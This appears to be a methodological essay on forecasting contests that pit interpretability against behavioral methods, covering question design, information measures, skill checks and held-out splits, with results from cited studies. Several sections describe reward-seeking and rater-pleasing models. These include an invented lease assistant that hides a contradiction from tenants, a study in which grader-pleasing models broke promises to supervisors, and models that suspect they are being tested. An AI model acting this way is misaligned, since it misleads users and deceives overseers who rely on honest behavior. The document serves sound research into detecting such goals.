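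Organizers can turn this into a yes/no question by asking whether the model will answer yes or no without mentioning that the clauses conflict. They can also ask how many of 30 answers to this message will do that. Both versions specify the situation and an act that a reader can recognize in a single answer.

The table gives invented forecasts for four such questions. It includes a third account, in which the model sounds certain about everything out of habit. The last two columns show how informative one run of the model would be, on average, if the rater-pleasing account were true.

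| Situation and act | Pleases raters | Helps tenants | Always sounds certain | Nats, pleaser against helper | Nats, pleaser against always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease is clear; answer gives the right date | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Any question; answer opens with a compliment | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clauses conflict, raters penalize doubt; firm answer that omits the conflict | 90% | 20% | 90% | 1.15 | 0 |
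| Clauses conflict, raters penalize false certainty; same act | 10% | 20% | 90% | 0.04 | 1.76 |

When a question has conflicting clauses and raters who penalize doubt, the third account predicts the same firm answer as one of the first two, so the question cannot separate those two accounts. Their predictions differ if the raters reward doubt instead. Organizers should therefore write questions in pairs that differ only in whether the raters penalize or reward doubt.

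### Situations in which two goals come apart

There is a formal version of this idea for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a true goal R and a proxy goal R̃, such as a mouse's finding the cheese and its going to the corner where the cheese usually lies. Write V(π; θ) for the average reward that a policy π earns in a situation θ. Then:

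- θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes V under R̃ also maximizes V under R;
- θ is C-distinguishing if some policy that maximizes V under R̃ falls short of the best possible V under R by more than C.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and moving the cheese can make it distinguishing. But a situation counts as distinguishing as long as *some* policy goes wrong in it. If the raters did not care whether the assistant mentioned the contradiction, a rater-pleaser could mention it or leave it out, and the situation would still be distinguishing. In a contest question, the two accounts must also give the act clearly different probabilities.

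Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy can follow the proxy everywhere and still come close to the best training reward if distinguishing situations are rare enough in training. So a few conflicts between tenants and raters in the training data would not rule out the rater-pleasing account. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, and training may produce a different one.

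*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gave language models a choice like the one in the lease example. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents, one to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other to believe the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers ran this experiment at two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At the late stage, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. At the early stage, the figures were 40% and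 24%.

The documents had to describe both the grader and the leadership to prevent what the researchers call belief transfer. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to serve them. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law prefers one style, reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and switched to that style. Once the documents gave the authorities conflicting preferences, the method identified whom each of three test models had been trained to please, at least on short programming tasks. In the lease example, the tenant's message guards against the same problem, because a helpful model cannot assume that this tenant wants a simple yes or no.

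The lease example puts the raters' preference in the model's instructions, where a capable model may take it for a test. Højmark and colleagues avoided this weakness. In one of their hand-picked transcripts, a model decided to follow users because it expected graders to reward that. A rater-pleaser with that belief would tell the tenant about the contradiction and look like a helper. As a precaution, organizers could check the model's written reasoning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), users claim to be graders, and a language-model judge records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, treats the grader as a reason to answer, or shows that the model suspects a test. The judge must quote a passage to support each finding. Organizers could report the runs in which the model suspects a test separately, although a model may suspect one without writing that down.

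### How much one question can tell

Suppose account A gives an act probability p and account B gives it probability q. If the act occurs, the odds in favor of A are multiplied by p/q, and if it doesn't, by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into sums, and the average change in the log-odds per run, if A is true, is

I(A:B) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

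This is the expected log-likelihood ratio, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *A robust optimization approach to experimental design for model discrimination* (2011) uses the more descriptive name "mean information for discrimination". With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

For the conflicting clauses, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. A firm answer multiplies the odds of the rater-pleasing account by 4.5, and an answer that mentions the conflict divides them by 8. If that account is true, the average evidence for it per question is 0.9 × 1.504 − 0.1 × 2.079, or about 1.15 nats. For the compliment, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, and the average is about 0.02 nats, so about 57 such questions provide as much evidence as one question about the conflicting clauses. Starting from even odds, the average evidence reaches 100 to 1 after about four questions like the first, or about 230 like the second.

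These calculations assume that the answers are independent and the predicted probabilities are exact. No account of a goal is precise enough to predict that compliments will appear in 60% of answers rather than 50%. If that estimate is slightly wrong, it will bias the evidence from all 57 repetitions in the same direction, whereas an error of ten percentage points would hardly matter for the question about conflicting clauses.

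The results on broken promises show that the same question can be much more informative for one model than for another. Suppose an observer watches one run of the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished, then guesses which documents that copy had read. At the late stage of training, the run would provide 1.72 nats of evidence on average. At the early stage it would provide 0.06 nats, so the observer would need about 28 runs to learn as much.

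The measure is asymmetric, as *KL-optimum designs* (2012) points out. If the helping account is true, the question about conflicting clauses yields 1.36 nats instead of 1.15. Organizers don't know which account is true, so they should compute both figures and use the smaller.

When a rival model's parameters are not fixed, the same paper measures the divergence from the closest version of that rival. This is useful for accounts of goals because they are easy to adjust. A defender of the helping account might say that the assistant took the raters' rule as advice on what tenants want, and that a helper would therefore give a firm answer 60% of the time. The divergence would then be only 0.23 nats. Defenders of both accounts should state their probabilities before the organizers choose a question.

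The general rule is to run the experiment on which the rival accounts' predictions differ most. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) applies this rule to models of how people play a game. When there are more than two models, it compares one with an average of the others, weighted by how probable they are.

A question can look informative when it isn't. Suppose one account says that the assistant will insult the tenant in 5% of runs and the other says 0.01%. An insult would multiply the odds by 500, but it will probably not happen, and the question is worth 0.26 nats on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, prefer a measure called the value of information because likelihood ratios ignore how likely the event is. It is the expected fall in uncertainty,

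VOI = H(prior) − E[H(posterior)],

where H is the entropy of the belief. It also depends on what people already believe. To someone undecided between the rater-pleasing and helping accounts, the question about conflicting clauses is worth 0.28 nats. Someone already 99% sure of either account would gain much less, about 0.01 nats if the favored account is that the model pleases raters.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

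Small changes in a question's wording can matter as much as the choice of situation. Dai and colleagues had language models propose questions whose answers should shift beliefs about a larger event, and measured the shift by how far prediction-market prices moved. After the Louvre jewel theft, one model asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved by 0.135 bits when the police made arrests, but only 0.002 bits when charges followed four days later. Other news may have affected those prices, and each figure comes from a single event, but the second move was clearly smaller because traders had already changed their minds by the time of the charges.

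In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) fix the wording of each question before they run any experiment. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behavior in language models, edits the prompt and measures whether the behavior changes. When it flags a behavior, a model writes a yes/no question that a reader could answer from a single response. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function with parameters called max and min. The question included a definition of the mistake and an instruction to answer "no" if the response gave no range. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the parameters were renamed a and b.

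Freezing the question stops anyone from adjusting the definition until a favored forecast comes true. The definition also has to cover garbled outputs and refusals. Højmark and colleagues discarded both and calculated rates from the remaining responses, which is reasonable when the subject is coding style. But suppose the assistant in the lease example refuses in 20 of 30 runs and gives a firm answer in the other ten. The rate of firm answers is 33% if refusals count as "no" and 100% if organizers discard them. One of the accounts may also predict refusals.

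Even a perfect classifier only estimates the model's rate. The standard error of a rate measured on n samples is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a rate measured from 30 samples is about 9 percentage points when the rate is 50% and about 5.5 points when it is 90%. The difference between two such rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many samples.

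Questions need a gap between the results that count as true and those that count as false. If organizers label a claim true whenever an edit changes the rate by at least 30 points, chance will decide the label for an edit whose real effect is 30 points. Karvonen and colleagues avoid most of these errors by counting a claim as true if the measured change is at least 50 points, counting it as false if the change is at most 15, and dropping everything between. Even so, an edit that really moves the rate from 65% to 35% would show a measured change of 15 points or less about 11% of the time, and the claim would count as false.

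Excluding claims with moderate effects makes a contest easier. A good forecaster should be unsure about these claims, and one who knows they are excluded never has to allow for them. Scores on the remaining claims will overstate how well either side forecasts ordinary cases.

Labels that summarize many runs raise a similar problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which contestants use a model's internals to judge whether it solves a mathematical problem robustly. The stated aim is to determine whether the model would also be right on every variant of the problem, but under the formal rule it is non-robust only if it fails on most of them, so a model that failed on 40% would count as robust. The organizers plan to leave out cases that are not clear-cut, which may remove many of these but would also make the test easier.

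Asking for the rate itself avoids choosing a threshold or dropping cases. It also keeps more information. Thirty runs of the compliment question provide about 0.60 nats of information for distinguishing exact predictions of 60% and 50%. Recording only whether at least 18 of the 30 answers contained a compliment reduces this to about 0.39 nats.

### Checking for skill

An assistant may give the tenant a firm answer because it failed to notice that the clauses conflict. That failure of skill would provide no evidence about its goal.

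*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the right order and has learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully, even though it could see its reward falling. Only the second case counts as pursuit of another goal, because the paper's definition requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable if it could quickly learn to do the task well, for example with a better prompt or a little further training.

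For the lease assistant, the check could be a separate prompt that shows the model the same two clauses, without mentioning the raters, and asks whether they conflict. If the model identifies the conflict in 28 of 30 runs, poor reading is an unlikely explanation for its firm answers to tenants. If it identifies the conflict in only 10, a model whose goal is to help will also give firm answers most of the time. Suppose such a model always gives a firm answer when it misses the conflict and does so 20% of the time when it sees it. Its overall rate of firm answers would be about 73%, and the value of the question would fall from 1.15 nats to about 0.09.

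Testing the rater-pleasing account also requires checking that the model knows what the raters prefer, because it can't please them otherwise. Højmark and colleagues found that their models could state what the synthetic documents had taught them when asked directly, but often didn't use it on a task. A model that doesn't use what it knows about the raters would behave like a helper whatever its goal.

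Organizers should run both checks before the contest opens and share the results with both sides or with neither. A failed check can result from a poor prompt, so it is worth trying another prompt before discarding the question.

The distinction also affects what a developer should do about a bad result. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions and a separate estimate of reward. A better model of the world should lead to fewer blunders, but it can make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal if the reward estimate is biased.

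### Who writes the questions, and which ones survive

If the interpretability side writes the questions, it will ask about situations where it has found something inside the model. The behavioral side will prefer situations close to those it has observed. Organizers have no stake in either method, but they have their own theories, and a question writer who hasn't thought of the third account of the lease assistant won't write a question that tests it.

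Looking inside the model may be less necessary for inventing questions than it seems. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words, had suggested the cause of a puzzling behavior. They described each behavior, without its cause, to two language models whose training data predated the publication. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This is a small sample, and such a tool could still help by drawing attention to behavior that nobody had noticed.

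Having language models write the questions is also risky. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions about world events, and only three clearly did better than a baseline of randomly chosen moments. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for the baseline. Stronger models wrote better questions, so later models may do better. Questions about a model's behavior may also be easier to write than questions about politics.

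In a fair contest, both sides would submit the same number of questions, each with the probabilities that the rival accounts imply. The organizers would add their own questions, discard any on which the accounts agree, and report scores separately by who wrote the question. Dai and colleagues give an unresolvable question a score of zero instead of dropping it, because a writer could otherwise gain from being vague. A contest could score each side's unresolvable questions the same way.

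Organizers can safely choose questions by how far the accounts' predictions diverge, since they do this before anyone knows which account is right. Choosing questions by outcome can bias the contest. For example, if organizers keep the questions whose answers surprised people who had watched the model, they select for the behavioral side's mistakes. CHIVE also screens for unexpected behavior, but its forecasters all see the unexpected response and predict the effect of an edit, so the surprise doesn't count directly against those who read only the transcript.

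Choosing questions on which one forecaster is unsure creates a similar bias. Karvonen and colleagues did this as a check when testing a model that reasons before it answers. They measured forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. The transcript-only baseline scored 0.87 overall and 0.78 on the 65% of claims where it had given a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Another method could outscore the baseline on this subset because the selection removed the baseline's most confident forecasts. None of the interpretability tools did, which makes their failure more convincing.

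Selecting easy questions can favor behavioral methods. Karvonen and colleagues kept claims whose cause a language-model judge considered concrete, then removed those that did not reproduce or that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this cut 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining causes can be stated clearly, and a careful reader of the transcript has a good chance of guessing them. Without the filters, scores were a few points lower, but the tools still did not help. Even the unfiltered set lacks cases with moderate effects, so we can't tell from it how including them would have changed the comparison.

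The filters did hide a difference between two other forecasters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B had been trained to predict how edits would affect its own behavior, and Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts. They scored about the same on the filtered claims, but on the full set Qwen's AUROC was 0.033 higher. Its advantage was concentrated in the claims with vague causes, where it scored 0.852 against Opus's 0.811. Neither forecaster used an interpretability tool, but filters could also hide the advantage of a tool that is strongest on causes that are hard to put into words.

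Selection can also distort the measured outcome. CHIVE takes a behavior's original rate from the same 30 responses that led the system to flag it. Some of those rates will be inflated by chance, which makes the behavior more likely to be flagged, so a flagged behavior's rate would tend to fall when measured again even if nobody edited the prompt. Organizers can avoid this by choosing questions from one batch of runs and measuring the outcomes on another.

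## Choosing a shift that neither side has seen

Even a well-written question tests little if one side has already watched the target model in the situation it describes. Anyone who had seen the coin agent run through an open wall could have forecast that it would do so again, even without access to its weights. Organizers therefore have to choose what will be new in the test, and this choice can reverse the result even with the same models and forecasters.

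### Four things that can be new

The table uses the invented lease assistant to show four kinds of shift and what organizers would have to keep from both sides.

| What is new | Example | What organizers hold out |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Tenants write in Portuguese for the first time | All of the assistant's answers in Portuguese |
| A combination | Contestants have seen Portuguese questions about flats and English questions about shops, but no Portuguese questions about shops | All answers to Portuguese questions about shops |
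| The training setting | The company trains another assistant for twice as long | The new assistant's answers in the test situations |
| A conflict between candidate goals | Two clauses contradict each other and the raters penalize doubt | All answers in situations where the rival accounts predict different acts |

In every row, the organizers hold out a whole category rather than a sample from it. If contestants have read 50 of the assistant's Portuguese answers, another 50 are no longer a shift for them. It is harder to tell whether Portuguese leases are new to the assistant, because few people outside a developer know what its model was trained on. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by defining a shift relative to the task. It changes input features that should not affect how the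 task is solved, such as the currency symbol in a question about prices.

Combinations can be new even when each part is familiar. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which entrants wrote code to rank trained image classifiers by how much worse they did on new images than on their training images. The public examples included one network design trained on an image collection called CIFAR-10 and another trained on one called SVHN. One of the private test sets contained networks of the second design trained on CIFAR-10.

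When the training setting is new, the held-out item is a model. Both sides may study how the new model behaves on ordinary inputs, and the interpretability side may read its weights, but nobody sees it in the test situations. Forecasts about new models are useful when the training run is expensive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a method that used only small models to predict whether a capability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

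The shared transcripts and the test need the strictest separation when the shift puts goals in conflict. The behavioral side could learn most of what it needs to know from one CoinRun level with the coin moved, whereas one answer in Portuguese would help it little in predicting the next. Organizers should therefore search the shared transcripts for situations in which the goals conflict by accident.

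### Two rules that fit the same strings

Li and colleagues combined a new training setting with a conflict between two candidate rules. They trained networks to answer true or false to strings of opening and closing parentheses. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Then:

- the equal-count rule answers true if o(n) = c(n);
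- the nested rule answers true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The equal-count rule and the nested rule both return true for `(())` and false for `(()`. The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree. The string `))((` has equal counts, but its closing parentheses come first, so the equal-count rule returns true and the nested rule returns false. Li and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 strings like this.

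They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had one, two or three layers, each with two or four attention heads, which are units that set how much each part of the input counts. They used three levels of weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five random sets of starting weights and three random orders of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

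On the test strings, 66 networks always answered true, as the equal-count rule predicts, and 28 answered false at least 90% of the time, as the nested rule predicts. Eighteen one-layer networks matched neither rule and answered true whenever the string began with an opening parenthesis. They were not relying on this shortcut on ordinary strings, because it gets many of those wrong and the networks were almost perfect on them. Testing only on ordinary strings would therefore have given no reason to suspect it.

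To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention at the end of ordinary strings, where the network gives its answer. A position violates the nested rule if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. Some heads separated violating positions from the others by giving every position of one kind more attention than any of the other kind. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds. They expected a network with at least one hierarchical head to follow the nested rule on the test strings.

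Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head answered false to more than half of the test strings. The forecast missed about a third of the networks that did this, because those networks had no hierarchical head. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule.

### How the split decided the winner

Li and colleagues then compared three forecasters on networks that the forecasters had not been fitted to:

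- the attention-head rule, which checks for a hierarchical head;
- a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which uses 15 statistics about attention on ordinary strings;
- a logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, which uses only the hyperparameters, meaning the depth, width and weight decay that the researchers chose before training.

They split the networks into fitting and test sets in two ways. In the random split, they fitted the forecasters on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120, repeating this 50 times. In the structured split, they held out all 30 networks that shared one combination of depth and weight decay. They could score the six of nine combinations that included networks of both kinds. The table gives the average AUROC for picking out the networks that follow the nested rule.

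| Forecaster | Random split | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The hyperparameter formula predicted better on the random split, but both interpretability methods beat it on the structured one. A random split puts networks with the same depth and weight decay on both sides. The fitting set contained, on average, about 16 close relatives of each test network, so the formula could learn how similar networks had behaved. An organizer who ran only the random split would have concluded that looking inside the networks was unnecessary.

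However, the formula's score fell to 0.54 because all 30 networks in a held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, so the formula can tell them apart only by width. Li and colleagues found that width had no significant effect on which rule a network learned. The formula was therefore bound to score close to 0.5, even if it had correctly forecast that a held-out combination would produce mostly nested networks. The attention-head rule requires no fitting, so its score must have fallen from 0.85 to 0.73 because the comparison was harder, not because it had too few examples.

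The structured split suits someone who has several models from the same recipe and wants to know which will go wrong. A developer choosing between recipes needs a different comparison, and hyperparameters might predict well there. To test that, organizers could hold out several hyperparameter combinations and rank all the networks from them together. They should decide which comparison they need before choosing a split.

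The comparison also doesn't fully test behavioral methods, because none of the three forecasters used the networks' outputs. All the networks were almost perfect on ordinary strings, but their confidence in those answers may have varied in a way that predicted the rule. So the results show that attention provides information that hyperparameters do not, but not that it would beat a careful analysis of the outputs.

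Random splits are also a problem outside interpretability. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that they consistently overestimated how well language processing systems would perform at test time. It recommends collecting more diverse data or, failing that, splitting the data so that the two parts differ as much as possible. Even these splits often overestimated performance in real use.

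### English questions

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn statements into questions. For example, a model should turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give the same answer on every training sentence, but different answers on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the main-clause rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

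All 79 models had the same architecture and training settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so a forecaster who knew only the hyperparameters could not tell them apart. All were perfect on ordinary sentences. Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary on at least 80% of ordinary sentences. The presence of such a head predicted the main-clause rule with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for general attention statistics.

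These figures look less impressive as yes/no forecasts. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the main-clause rule on most of the unfamiliar sentences, and those models made up 85% of all the models that did so. From these percentages, about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule. Forecasting that every model would follow it would have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for forecasts based on whether each model had the head.

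### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads produced the behavior they predicted. They used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes, by forcing every head in the parentheses networks to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols.

The hierarchical heads were mostly of two types. Violation-detecting heads always gave more attention to positions that violate the nested rule. Sign-matching heads did so only when the last position was itself a violation, and otherwise favored positions that obey the rule. Both types predicted that a network would follow the nested rule. After ablation, networks that had violation-detecting heads on the test strings followed the rule less, as one would expect, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more, so those heads had been making the networks less likely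 to follow the rule. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each attention pattern with its average, gave the same result. In the language models, ablation changed behavior by less than one percentage point on average.

Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning the nested rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. By-products can be useful for prediction. The paper compares this to genetics, where studies link red hair to painkiller tolerance although nobody thinks the hair itself changes the drug's effect.

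Ablation on ordinary strings would not have revealed the problem, because it lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average and its effects there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on the test strings. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for ablation on familiar inputs but are unreliable elsewhere. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings also switched to consistently favoring violations on the test strings.

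### Does a forecast need a causal explanation?

Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist position that a scientific model is good enough if it predicts what people will observe. They don't require a hierarchical head to be part of the mechanism, only to reveal which rule the network follows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that findings about a network's internals need causal support to carry over to new conditions.

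They distinguish three levels of evidence, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

1. Activations in a layer may predict whether the model refuses. This shows that refusal can be read from the layer, but not that the layer produces it.
2. Changing those activations may change how often the model refuses. This shows an effect under the conditions tested, which may not extend to new ways of tricking the model.
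3. For one prompt on which the model complied, a researcher may ask what change in activations would have made it refuse. Answering that for other prompts requires a model of how the network's parts depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues warn that evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. An earlier layer might encode some other property of the prompt that affects both the activations and the refusal. If so, the activations would predict refusal until someone wrote prompts in which the two no longer occurred together.

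Li and colleagues could accept all of this, because they claim only an association and tested it on other networks. However, their method depends on having many networks. The random forest and the logistic regression learned from the test-string answers of networks similar to the target. The attention-head rule needed no such fitting, but the researchers found out how reliable it was only by running many networks on the test strings. A developer with one large model has no such set of networks, and so needs another reason to expect that a pattern observed on familiar inputs will predict behavior on new ones. A causal explanation could provide that reason, but the weak correlation between the two sets of ablation effects shows that causal evidence from familiar inputs may not hold for new ones either.

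A contest can test the two positions with a shift that breaks the suspected association. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that an interpretation that has found a real mechanism should predict behavior when a shift preserves the mechanism and breaks competing shortcuts. If forecasts based only on an association stayed accurate across many such shifts, the case for requiring causal evidence would be weaker.

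### Forecasting errors from a known mechanism

Huang and colleagues worked mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using its causal mechanisms to predict whether it would answer correctly. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found that language models solve this by checking the price against each bound and combining the results. Huang and colleagues started with a description like this and looked for where the model stores each intermediate result. They copied part of the activations from one input into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed as the description implies.

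They then use the mechanism to make forecasts in two ways. In counterfactual simulation, they give the model a new input and copy the activations that hold the intermediate result into runs on several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. If those runs consistently give the answers implied by the mechanism, the model is probably using its usual method on the new input, and they forecast a correct answer. In symbols, the forecast estimates

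P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)],

where Y is the answer, V is the intermediate result and B is everything else in the activations. The average over B tests whether V leads to the same answer against many backgrounds. In value probing, they train a classifier to recognize the possible values of V and use its confidence as the forecast. This is cheaper but usually less accurate.

They compared these methods with two others that don't use the mechanism. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer. The correctness probe is a classifier trained on activations at the last token of the prompt, using examples of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method, first on familiar inputs and then under one shift for each task. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

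| Task | Shift | Confidence score | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person mentioned only once | Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Judge whether a price is in a range | Another currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Name a city's country | Examples only from Suriname | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
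| Answer exam questions | An extra option that claims A is correct | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Refuse to discuss Harry Potter | Rephrased question | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation came first on only two of the five tasks, but under these shifts it came first on all five. It was best on eight of the ten shifts that Huang and colleagues tried. As with the parentheses, testing only on familiar data would have led to a different winner.

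The results partly support Joshi and colleagues, because the methods that held up best used activations with a known causal role. But some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer and still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Together with the sign-matching heads, these activations suggest that causal influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good forecast.

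Counterfactual simulation also differs from the forecast in the parentheses experiment because it needs the model's activations and answer on the new input, so it can detect a probable mistake only after the model has run. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues examined each target network only on ordinary strings. Organizers therefore have to state whether the interpretability side may read activations on the test inputs before it commits to a forecast.

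The method also requires an account of the mechanism for each task. For the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model picks an option, and counterfactual simulation had a smaller lead. The confidence score was the only method they compared that ignores activations. They didn't test a forecaster who had read the prompts and studied the model's earlier mistakes, and who might therefore notice that unfamiliar currencies or misleading options cause errors.

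### How large the shift should be

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of a shift. In the task about cities, the prompt gives two examples of a city and its country, then asks for the country of a third city. The model was right 90% of the time on ordinary prompts, but it was more likely to be wrong when both examples came from the same country and the third city was in a different one. The table shows the results for five of the seven countries they tried.

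| Country in both examples | Model's accuracy | AUROC, confidence score | AUROC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

A contest on the Vietnam examples would have ended in a tie, and the interpretability side would have clearly won one on the Suriname examples. Neither result alone would describe the two methods well. Organizers should use a series of increasingly large shifts and report the scores for each, so that readers can see where one method starts to fail.

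The shift should be large enough that simple extrapolation from familiar behavior is sometimes wrong, but not so large that the model stops attempting the task, because then anyone who always forecasts failure will do well. Huang and colleagues kept the instructions explicit and used only prompts on which fewer than 10% of the answers were invalid. The skill check for the lease assistant would serve the same purpose in a contest about goals.

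A drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of a shift's size because it describes the effect on the model, not how different the inputs are. Huang and colleagues say only that it might reflect the shift's size. Organizers also have to run the model to measure it. The series should include shifts that seemed likely to matter but didn't, for the same reason that a contest with planted objectives needs some models without them.

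Large shifts can also make interpretability tools work less well. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders and similar tools that describe activations with a fixed dictionary of features. The researchers found that a shift changes which directions the model uses in activation space, so a dictionary learned on familiar inputs no longer lines up with those directions. They measure this mismatch as a distance between the two sets of directions, and prove that the distance limits how much worse the dictionary can fit the new activations.

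Lim and colleagues' remedy is to realign the dictionary using activations from the new inputs, without labels or further training. This matched or beat methods that retrain the dictionary. They measured how faithfully the dictionary represents the model's computation and did not test forecasts of behavior. But their work suggests that an interpretability side that relies on sparse autoencoders may do worse as the shift grows, unless the rules let it realign its tools on unlabeled test inputs. It would then be fair to let the behavioral side read the same inputs.

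### Holding out models as well as inputs

A contest can have thousands of new inputs and still provide little evidence about new models. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical research, uses eye scans to illustrate the problem. If a study puts the scan of a patient's left eye in the training data and the scan of the right eye in the test data, the test doesn't measure performance on new patients. Both scans have to go in the same set. Repeating the split many times makes the result depend less on one arbitrary division, but it doesn't correct the mistake of splitting by eye instead of by patient.

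A model's answers are correlated because they come from the same training. Li and colleagues found that most networks followed one rule fairly consistently, so a forecaster who saw a network's answers to a few test strings could guess most of the others. A thousand answers from one network therefore count as little more than one observation of which rule training produces. Likewise, the 50 random draws in their random split made the score of 0.95 more precise but did not make it informative about unfamiliar training settings.

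Contests should often hold out whole training runs, because the same training setup can produce networks that behave differently. Among parentheses networks with the same hyperparameters, a different set of starting weights or order of the data could shift how often a network followed the nested rule by more than 90 percentage points. A forecaster who studied one network and assumed that the next run would behave the same way could be far off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise warns that forecasts based on a single training run are uncertain.

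The competition that Jiang and colleagues organized used whole networks as its test cases. According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), it covered 550 networks in eight groups, four of which the organizers held out. Three of the held-out groups used image collections that did not appear in the public ones. To stop a method from winning merely by detecting, say, a network's depth, the organizers scored it with the conditional mutual information

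I(V_g; V_μ | O).

For a pair of networks, V_μ indicates which one the method ranks higher, and V_g indicates which one has the larger gap between its performance on training images and on new ones. O stands for the hyperparameters the two networks share. The score therefore measures what a method adds for someone who already knows those hyperparameters, much as the structured split did for the parentheses networks.

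*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which used evidence from both inside the network and its behavior. It combined a measure of how well a network's hidden layers separate the classes of images with the network's accuracy on blends of training images. However, the competition tested forecasts about new networks but not about how a network treats a new kind of input, because the new images came from the same collections as each network's training images.

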